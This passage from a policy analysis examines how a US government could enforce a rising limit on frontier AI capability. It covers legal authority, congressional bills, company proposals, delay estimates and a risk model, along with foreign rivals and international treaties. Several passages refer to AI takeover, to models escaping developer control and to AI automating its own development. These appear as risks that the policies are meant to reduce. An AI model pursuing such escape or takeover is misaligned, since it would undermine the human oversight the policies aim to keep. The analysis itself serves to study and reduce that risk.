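American courts have also been wary of letting private bodies make binding rules. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company helps calculate the charges. It did so partly because a federal agency keeps control of the decisions. Under a capability limit, Epoch AI or a competitor could similarly supply the scores, and an agency could decide whether to adopt them.

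Congress could put the purpose and the criteria in the law and leave the choice of tests to the agency. For example, the law could require a measure that tells the best current models apart, stays frozen during each round of decisions and has a published margin of error. The law would have to delegate this choice explicitly because, under *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to the agency.

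An agency also can't adopt a method that nobody has developed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this objection to OpenAI's proposed federal framework, whose most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill responding to the July open letter, would at least start collecting data. It would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can develop later models, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

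### What existing AI laws compel

The EU's AI Act already contains most of the five powers. Developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" have extra duties to test their models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and guard against theft. The European Commission can use benchmarks to assess whether a model has such capabilities, and the Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can change that threshold without new legislation. It can also demand access to a model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

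But the Act sets no limit on how capable a model may be. A developer may put any model on the market if it manages the risks well enough. The Act also focuses on models that companies supply in Europe, whereas a limit meant to slow automated research has to cover the models that companies keep for themselves.

California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and in California they must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. Both laws define catastrophic risk by the harm done, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the deaths, injuries or damage must come from a single incident. Neither law sets a maximum capability, so a company that follows its published framework can keep building stronger models.

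Part of the reason is political. Amodei wrote in June that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far focused on measures such as transparency laws and export controls, partly because most policymakers wouldn't consider anything stronger. Amodei called those measures "not enough".

### Whether the president could act alone

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to pace AI development, with little preparation. Readers of its proposal objected that no federal statute mentions capability caps or frontier training runs. A president acting without Congress would have to stretch a law written for another purpose.

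One candidate is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. A model that an American company trains in the United States for its own researchers doesn't fit these conditions well. The Supreme Court has also read the act narrowly, holding by 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that it doesn't authorise tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorise powers of great economic or political importance. A cap on the whole AI industry would probably face the same objection.

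The Defense Production Act lets a president put military orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Presidents have mainly used it to increase production, so using it to restrict production would be new. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the act to make developers report large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order is a better precedent for compelling information than for setting a ceiling.

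Export controls have had more effect, since they led Anthropic to suspend two models in the summer. They restrict transfers of technology to foreigners, including foreign employees in the United States, so they could seriously disrupt a company's research. But they would give the government little power over a team of American citizens using a model within the country.

Officials also have informal power, because AI companies want government contracts and good relations with the White House. A company may delay a model for a few weeks rather than go to court. It would have much more reason to sue over a rule that restricted its research for years, and its competitors would have less reason to comply while the case continued.

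One reader estimated that a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule, but it could take less. Even after the Enron scandal, Congress took about eight months to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting. Once a law passes, an agency normally publishes a draft rule, collects comments and answers them before it issues a final rule. This often takes one to two years, and companies can then sue. Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after September 11, 2001. Congress could also save time by writing the first limit into the law or by ordering the agency to issue a temporary rule before collecting comments. Even two years could be too long, however, if AI companies automate their research by 2028.

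### The American proposals of late 2026

| Proposal | Who would test models | Who could stop a model | Main gap for a capability limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary | Most measures would start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A new regulator, by refusing approval | Approval is for release, so internal models could go further |
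| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | A new regulator, if the model is dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Private evaluators that certify themselves | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Nobody could set standards without a new law |
| Amodei's principles | Government agencies or firms they license | The government, including during training | Better safeguards would let a model exceed the threshold |

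The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three congressional proposals that directly addresses the speed of progress. Hashim and colleagues report that, under the Act, CAISI could make companies specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on what goes into development. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

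This wording would allow a rising limit, but it doesn't create one. It specifies no index or yearly rate, and no event would trigger a bound, because CAISI could choose whether to impose one. The wording also suggests that each company would state its own bound and keep to it. If so, CAISI would need the power to reject bounds that were too generous and to make companies use the same measure. Otherwise a company might promise slower growth on a test its models had nearly saturated.

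At the ECI's recent trend, the frontier would gain 21 points in the eighteen months before CAISI could impose its first bound. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but the sponsors describe that power as a way to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). A model a few points over a general limit would rarely qualify.

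Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could limit products, though not internal models, by announcing that it would approve nothing above a certain score. The FRONTIER Act mainly aims to make developers more transparent. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls the July version "a visibility bill at heart", with annual independent audits for large developers and an emergency power. The revised bill would let the government block dangerous models, but without binding standards, a regulator would struggle to justify blocking a model for its score alone.

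Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, which Politico published in October, would make a capability limit almost impossible. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

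The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking the model. The article also quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who objects that the court would not have to consider the harm from allowing it. Hashim thinks the draft did have good provisions on security and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the passage that overrides state laws.

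Amodei's five principles, published six weeks later, go much further:

1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed firms would test the models, and the government could block a release, internal use or training.
3. Embedded evaluators would check each company's safety practices.
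4. A waiting period would limit the use of new models in AI research.
5. A qualified agency would block models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fifth principle is what Amodei means by pacing. In September, Amodei also considered limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research, but now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh compares the second and fifth principles together to a licence to train. To apply the fifth, an agency would need the five powers that a capability limit needs, plus a way to judge whether safeguards were good enough. In that respect it is a capability trigger with legal force, and would be harder to enforce than a fixed score.

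### Who should decide

OpenAI's leaders would leave more to the companies. In 2023 OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. But in an essay published on the same day as Amodei's principles, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on AI capability that would rise only as safeguards were shown to work. This is effectively an adaptive limit, though Parekh points out that they gave the government no role and proposed no enforcement.

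Many safety and consumer groups want the government, not AI companies, to set binding safety standards. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations urged the Senate to give the government that power and to make independent audits mandatory. Lifland accepts that officials would have to make contested judgements about risk, but prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the public interest against their own.

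*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei has consistently supported only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making competitors adopt tests that Anthropic already uses. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent without government force behind them, since they could expect to earn far more by joining the company. The leaked draft supports the charge that industry leaders would write rules that suit them, because it would have made Anthropic's own models harder to block. The November principles count against that charge, since they would let the government stop Anthropic's training runs. But the principles are still only an essay, and a better test will be whether Anthropic's next draft bill includes that power.

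Companies have good reason to fear arbitrary decisions. Hashim thinks the leaked draft reflects Anthropic's experience of a capricious government that had singled it out. Amodei's later principles address this fear by requiring a defined administrative process. A published limit would also help, but officials could still favour one company through their choice of tests. They should therefore have to publish the measure and their reasons before they know which models it would block.

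Congress could set the limit's starting level, the default increase and the largest change an agency could make by itself, because Congress is better placed to decide how much risk the country should accept. The agency could choose the tests and respond to new evidence within those bounds. Courts could review the agency's decisions.

The remaining dispute is over whether federal law should override state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. By December, none of the three main proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a floor, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second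 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly supports this position. For a capability limit, a floor would let California set a lower maximum than the federal one. If California also chose a different index, the same model could pass one test and fail the other, so Congress might allow stricter state limits but require every state to use the federal measure.

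## Whether a limit slows development, and at what cost

Even if a government enforced a capability limit, developers might reach dangerous capabilities almost as soon as they would have without it. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how long such a limit would delay them. The closest estimates are for rules on computing power and on the use of new models in research, and they all come from the AI Futures Project or rely on its model of AI progress.

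### Estimates of delay

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |
| 60- to 90-day wait before new models help with research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
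| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's estimate of the delay is much smaller because Anthropic's other research continues, so the postponed run can start with better algorithms. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than modeled. The estimate also leaves out Anthropic's other measures, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

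A 60-day wait delays superintelligence by more than 60 days because it slows each round in which AI improves AI. In estimating the delay, Lifland generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock get similar results, but they use the same AI Futures Project model, so the agreement is weak evidence that either estimate is right.

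Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year depends on how much a company slows down when it has less compute for research. The LessWrong post *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a tenfold cut would make takeoff, the period in which AI takes over its own development, about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown is less than tenfold because the company keeps its existing models and continues to find better algorithms, which get more out of its remaining chips.

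The post's argument leads to a simple formula. Suppose the cut divides research effort by k, and β measures how quickly new algorithms become harder to find. Then

slowdown = (k × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

With k = 4 and β = 1, for example, takeoff would be about 6.3 times slower. If new algorithms never became harder to find, β would be zero and the slowdown would be only fourfold. If they became extremely hard to find, the slowdown would approach the full tenfold.

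Scaled down in the same way, a cut from 64% to 15% of compute would make takeoff about three times slower. But the formula assumes compute stays constant after the cut, which a percentage cap wouldn't ensure. Larsen and Dean think even a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

The delay from a capability limit is easier to calculate, as long as the limit holds. If the frontier would otherwise gain 14 index points a year, a limit that rises by 8.4 points a year would delay a milestone 21 points away by one year. It is much harder to predict whether companies would evade the limit and how fast they would have advanced without it. Of the policies that anyone has compared with compute caps, the closest to a capability limit is the freeze that elifland and romeo describe, which covers only the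 models that companies use for AI research.

### How a delay reduces risk

A delay helps only if people use the time to make AI safer. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) names three abilities needed to develop AI safely: making progress on safety, judging risk, and restraining capabilities when necessary. A capability limit provides only the third of these.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how valuable restraint is when nobody knows how productive safety research is. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, and the leading country can delay for about a year before a rival catches up. The model's main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, including the 75% and 40% chances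 of catastrophe that underlie the group's own risk ceiling.

Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months. At full speed, half of it goes to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The chance of catastrophe in a given month depends on

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of running models at the current level, k is the danger of each further gain in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The hazard halves each time S grows by about 0.69.

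Slowing down spreads the same capability gains over more months. Making those gains is just as dangerous, but people live with each dangerous model for longer, so slowing down would make a catastrophe more likely if safety research achieved nothing. In Gan's scenario, minimum compute shares like the AI Futures Project's would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a long lag on the models used for research would raise it by 16.8 points.

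Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan infers a figure of 8.3% a month by assuming that a 12-month pause would produce the improvement from 75% to 40%. The figure therefore has no more evidence behind it than the AI Futures Project's original judgment.

Gan then asks whether a regulator could keep risk below about 1.6% per company per month with no more than a year of delay. Without safety research, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so it would have to halve almost six times. With all compute devoted to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan estimates, no policy could meet both limits.

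A policy that Gan calls "learn-then-replay" can keep them if productivity is at least 69% of the estimate. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then follow its original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and keep using the rest for safety. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

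These results follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments, which are more pessimistic than most. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. The model also assumes that companies obey the rules and that early safety research fully protects later models. If half the knowledge from that research became useless as models improved, learn-then-replay would require safety research to be more productive than Gan estimates.

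Gan doesn't model a capability limit, but Gan's model includes both rules that fix the level of risk, such as a risk ceiling, and rules that fix the dates when new capabilities arrive, such as compute shares, pauses and lags. Under a risk ceiling, those dates depend on how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling causes 12 months of delay if safety research is as productive as expected, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Under the rules that fix dates, the level of risk varies instead.

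A limit that rises by a fixed amount each year sets the earliest date for each level of capability. It controls those dates more firmly than a compute cap does, because better algorithms can't bring them forward. If safety research goes badly, the schedule still allows the next models, and they will be more dangerous than lawmakers expected. An adaptive limit, which rises only after there is evidence of safety, works more like a risk ceiling, so it could last much longer than anyone had planned.

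A rising limit would add the most time late in development. In Gan's full-speed scenario, models cover the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, when three quarters of the danger also occurs. A limit that rose evenly would hardly affect the slow first year but would greatly lengthen those final months, when the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable. But in Gan's main scenario, early delay is more valuable because safety research at the start protects every later model. After about month 16, waiting does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains for safety research to protect.

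If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best start for a year-long pause moves from the beginning to about month nine. Gan also tested rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research might work, and the rules that moved compute into safety research early reduced risk most consistently. A capability limit doesn't move compute into safety research by itself, so a government should combine it with a minimum share of compute for safety research, starting before the limit begins to restrict development.

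### Progress that builds up behind the limit

While a limit holds scores down, researchers keep finding better algorithms and manufacturers keep improving their chips. Suppose the frontier could gain 14 points a year but the limit rises by only 7. After three years, companies could in principle build models 21 points above the limit. If the government then repealed the limit, they might make a year and a half's progress in the time it takes to train one model. The real gap would probably be smaller, since researchers would have had weaker AI to help them.

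*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* uses a six-month pause on training to show how a slowdown could backfire. When the pause ends, companies have cheaper chips and better algorithms, so progress is faster than it would have been. If this faster progress happens during what the article calls a critical window, a range of capabilities in which preparation is especially useful, people would have slightly less time in the window than if there had been no pause.

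The article argues for a cap that rises slowly until the window has passed. This lengthens the most useful period and releases some of the stored progress along the way. The overhang still grows if algorithms and chips improve faster than the cap rises, but more slowly than it would under a pause. One way to avoid a jump in capabilities when the limit ends is to keep it until progress slows by itself, for example because useful new ideas have become hard to find.

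The government should also keep each increase small. If the limit rose by 7 points every January, several companies could release models 7 points better in the same week. Monthly increases of about 0.6 points would allow the same progress over the year without the jump.

A fast catch-up after a pause isn't necessarily more dangerous in Gan's model, because the company has more compute by then and spends less time at each of the most dangerous levels. A 12-month pause at the start reduces the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. But this result assumes that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. People worry about overhang mainly because a sudden jump leaves no time to test models or fix problems. If faster gains are more dangerous, the pause could increase the chance of catastrophe.

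An overhang also makes the limit harder to enforce, because a company that could gain 21 points by cheating has a much stronger reason to try than one that could gain 3. To slow the overhang's growth, a government could also cap research compute, which would restrict the search for better algorithms. Stopping chip factories from improving, or restricting research at universities and start-ups, would cost far more.

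### Falling costs and new developers

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If training costs fell that fast, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $77 million after one year and $6 million after two. Many companies could then soon reach a fixed ceiling that only a few could reach at first.

However, Epoch AI illustrated the trend with the price of answering test questions, which is a cost of running models, not training them. Training costs probably fall more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 3.5 each year. At that rate, the $1 billion model would still cost about $290 million to train after one year and $23 million after three, or less if chips also became cheaper.

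The expense of reaching the limit depends heavily on how fast the limit rises. Suppose ten times as much compute adds 8 index points, as in the earlier example of a training forecast. If the limit rose by 7 points a year, reaching it would require 7.5 times as much compute each year, before any gain in efficiency. That would more than cancel a 3.5-fold yearly improvement in algorithms, so reaching the limit would become more expensive over time. If the limit rose by 3 points a year, reaching it would require only 2.4 times as much compute each year and would become cheaper. On these assumptions, reaching the limit becomes more expensive over time if it rises by more than about 4.4 points a year.

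A strict limit therefore gives more time, but more developers may gradually reach it. Auditors would need enough staff to cover all of them, and small companies might be harder to find than today's six developers. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that a limit could eventually become impossible to enforce for this reason. The government would then have to raise the limit faster or restrict chips and research directly.

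If the cost of running a model falls 13-fold a year, a company with the same budget could run 13 times as many copies of a permitted model after one year and 169 times as many after two. A limit that applies only to single copies will weaken each year if many copies working together can do what one copy can't.

### Foreign rivals

The usual objection to a domestic limit is that China would overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, and Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

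If Chinese developers kept gaining 14 points a year while an American limit rose by 7, an American lead of 4 to 8 months would disappear in 8 to 16 months. If the limit rose by 10 points a year, the lead would disappear in 14 to 28 months. On these figures, the United States could try a moderate limit alone for a year or so, but it couldn't keep a strict one for many years without falling behind.

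China would probably slow down too, because Chinese developers learn from American models and algorithms. A limit would leave them with weaker models to distil or steal. The AI Futures Project estimates that even if the United States stopped completely, China would need about a year to catch up. It also points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from a foreign government. If American companies raced ahead, China might soon obtain the results. Time spent improving security could therefore lengthen the American lead in the end.

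These two arguments partly work against each other, because an American limit slows China less as American companies get better at preventing theft and distillation. A government couldn't count on getting the full benefit of both better security and a slowdown abroad.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage is compute, because the United States has about nine times as much as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times faster at equal capability. The American company could therefore slow down for a while and still catch up. In the meantime, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, including several defenders for every Chinese attacker.

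This advantage would be less useful under a capability limit than under the cap on research spending that Parrack mainly has in mind. American companies could run more copies of a permitted model, but extra copies may not make up for a large gap in ability. The companies would still have any better algorithms they had found while the limit was in force. This overhang makes a limit risky to lift, but it would also be a reserve against China, provided nobody stole the algorithms.

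Parrack considers several ways the argument could fail. China might combine its compute in one project while American companies kept theirs separate, export controls might stop working, or the United States might lose its lead without noticing in time. The last is especially relevant to a capability limit, because the government would need to know the scores of China's secret models as well as its own companies' models. Public scores would reveal a lost lead only after Chinese developers released their models, or not at all if they kept the best ones private.

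Leicht calls it a blunder to halt AI development and resume later in a worse position, but sees pacing as different because the government can speed up again. Speeding up, however, could mean abandoning the limit just as models became most dangerous, with two countries racing at close to the same level. Lifland makes the opposite criticism of a purely domestic slowdown, arguing that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China.

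### What an international agreement would add

The AI Futures Project thinks a domestic slowdown can gain about a year at most, while an international one could gain years or even decades. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would do this by slowing research, making companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. It would also make all AI research public, which would help inspectors and reduce the reward for finding better algorithms, since competitors would get them too.

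Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a treaty against premature superintelligence, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous research as well as training compute. People could keep using today's safe applications. The limits on research would slow the build-up of algorithms, which a limit on benchmark scores alone would not do.

An agreement between rival governments would take longer to set up and would need much stronger verification. The governments might not agree on who should do the audits, and either could hide chips from inspectors. A capability limit would be especially hard to verify because each country would have to let foreigners test its best models, including those with military uses. Inspectors can count chips without learning how the models work, so a treaty should rely mainly on compute and use capability scores as a secondary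 check.

A long agreement would also leave a larger overhang if it collapsed. Countries might have huge numbers of chips that they weren't using to improve AI, and could turn them all to research at once. Because of this danger, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" as part of Plan A.

Lifland and the rest of the group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. A rising limit would be easier to offer in these talks than a permanent pause, because both sides could keep improving their models. But China would have less reason to agree if it expected the American limit to let it catch up without limiting its own models.

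### Benefits forgone

A limit that slowed development would delay better AI, including AI that could help with medicine, science and ordinary work. A limit based on a general index would hold back useful abilities, such as GPT-6 Astra's mathematics, along with dangerous ones. The delay could also set back safety research, since stronger models might have helped with it.

Gan's estimates of lost services are a rare attempt to quantify such losses. The version of learn-then-replay in which customers lose 13% of the services' value over five years gives them nothing for the first two and a half years, because every chip goes to safety research or development. If safety research is as productive as Gan estimates, another version needs only 7.5 months of it at the start. That reduces the five-year loss to 4.1%, but customers still lose about half of the value in the first two years. Few companies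 or governments could easily accept either early loss, even if the five-year total looks small.

A capability limit would hurt customers less at first, because companies could keep serving them and might give them compute that would otherwise have gone to research. In Gan's model, the value of services grows with the square root of compute multiplied by quality. If customers received 70% of a company's compute instead of 45%, they would get about 25% more value from the same models. But better models would have more than tripled the value of services over the whole takeoff period, so customers would lose more as the delay lengthened.

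Some of the progress lost to a limit might not have happened anyway. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If a slower schedule prevented some of these setbacks, the real delay from a limit would be smaller than an estimate that assumes uninterrupted progress.

Gan reports lost services and reduced risk separately and doesn't weigh one against the other. A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on the original risk. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy all five years of services. With a 75% chance of catastrophe, full-speed development would deliver on average 25% of their value. The policy that gives up 13% of the services would deliver about 80%, because it keeps the other 87% and has a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

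If the risk at full speed were only 5%, and the policy reduced it in the same proportion, full speed would deliver 95% and the policy about 87%. Counting services alone, the 13% policy is worthwhile only if the original risk is above about 14%, and the policy with the smaller loss only if it is above about 4%. The survey medians of 5% to 10% fall between these thresholds. Both thresholds would be far lower if the calculation also counted the lives lost in a catastrophe.
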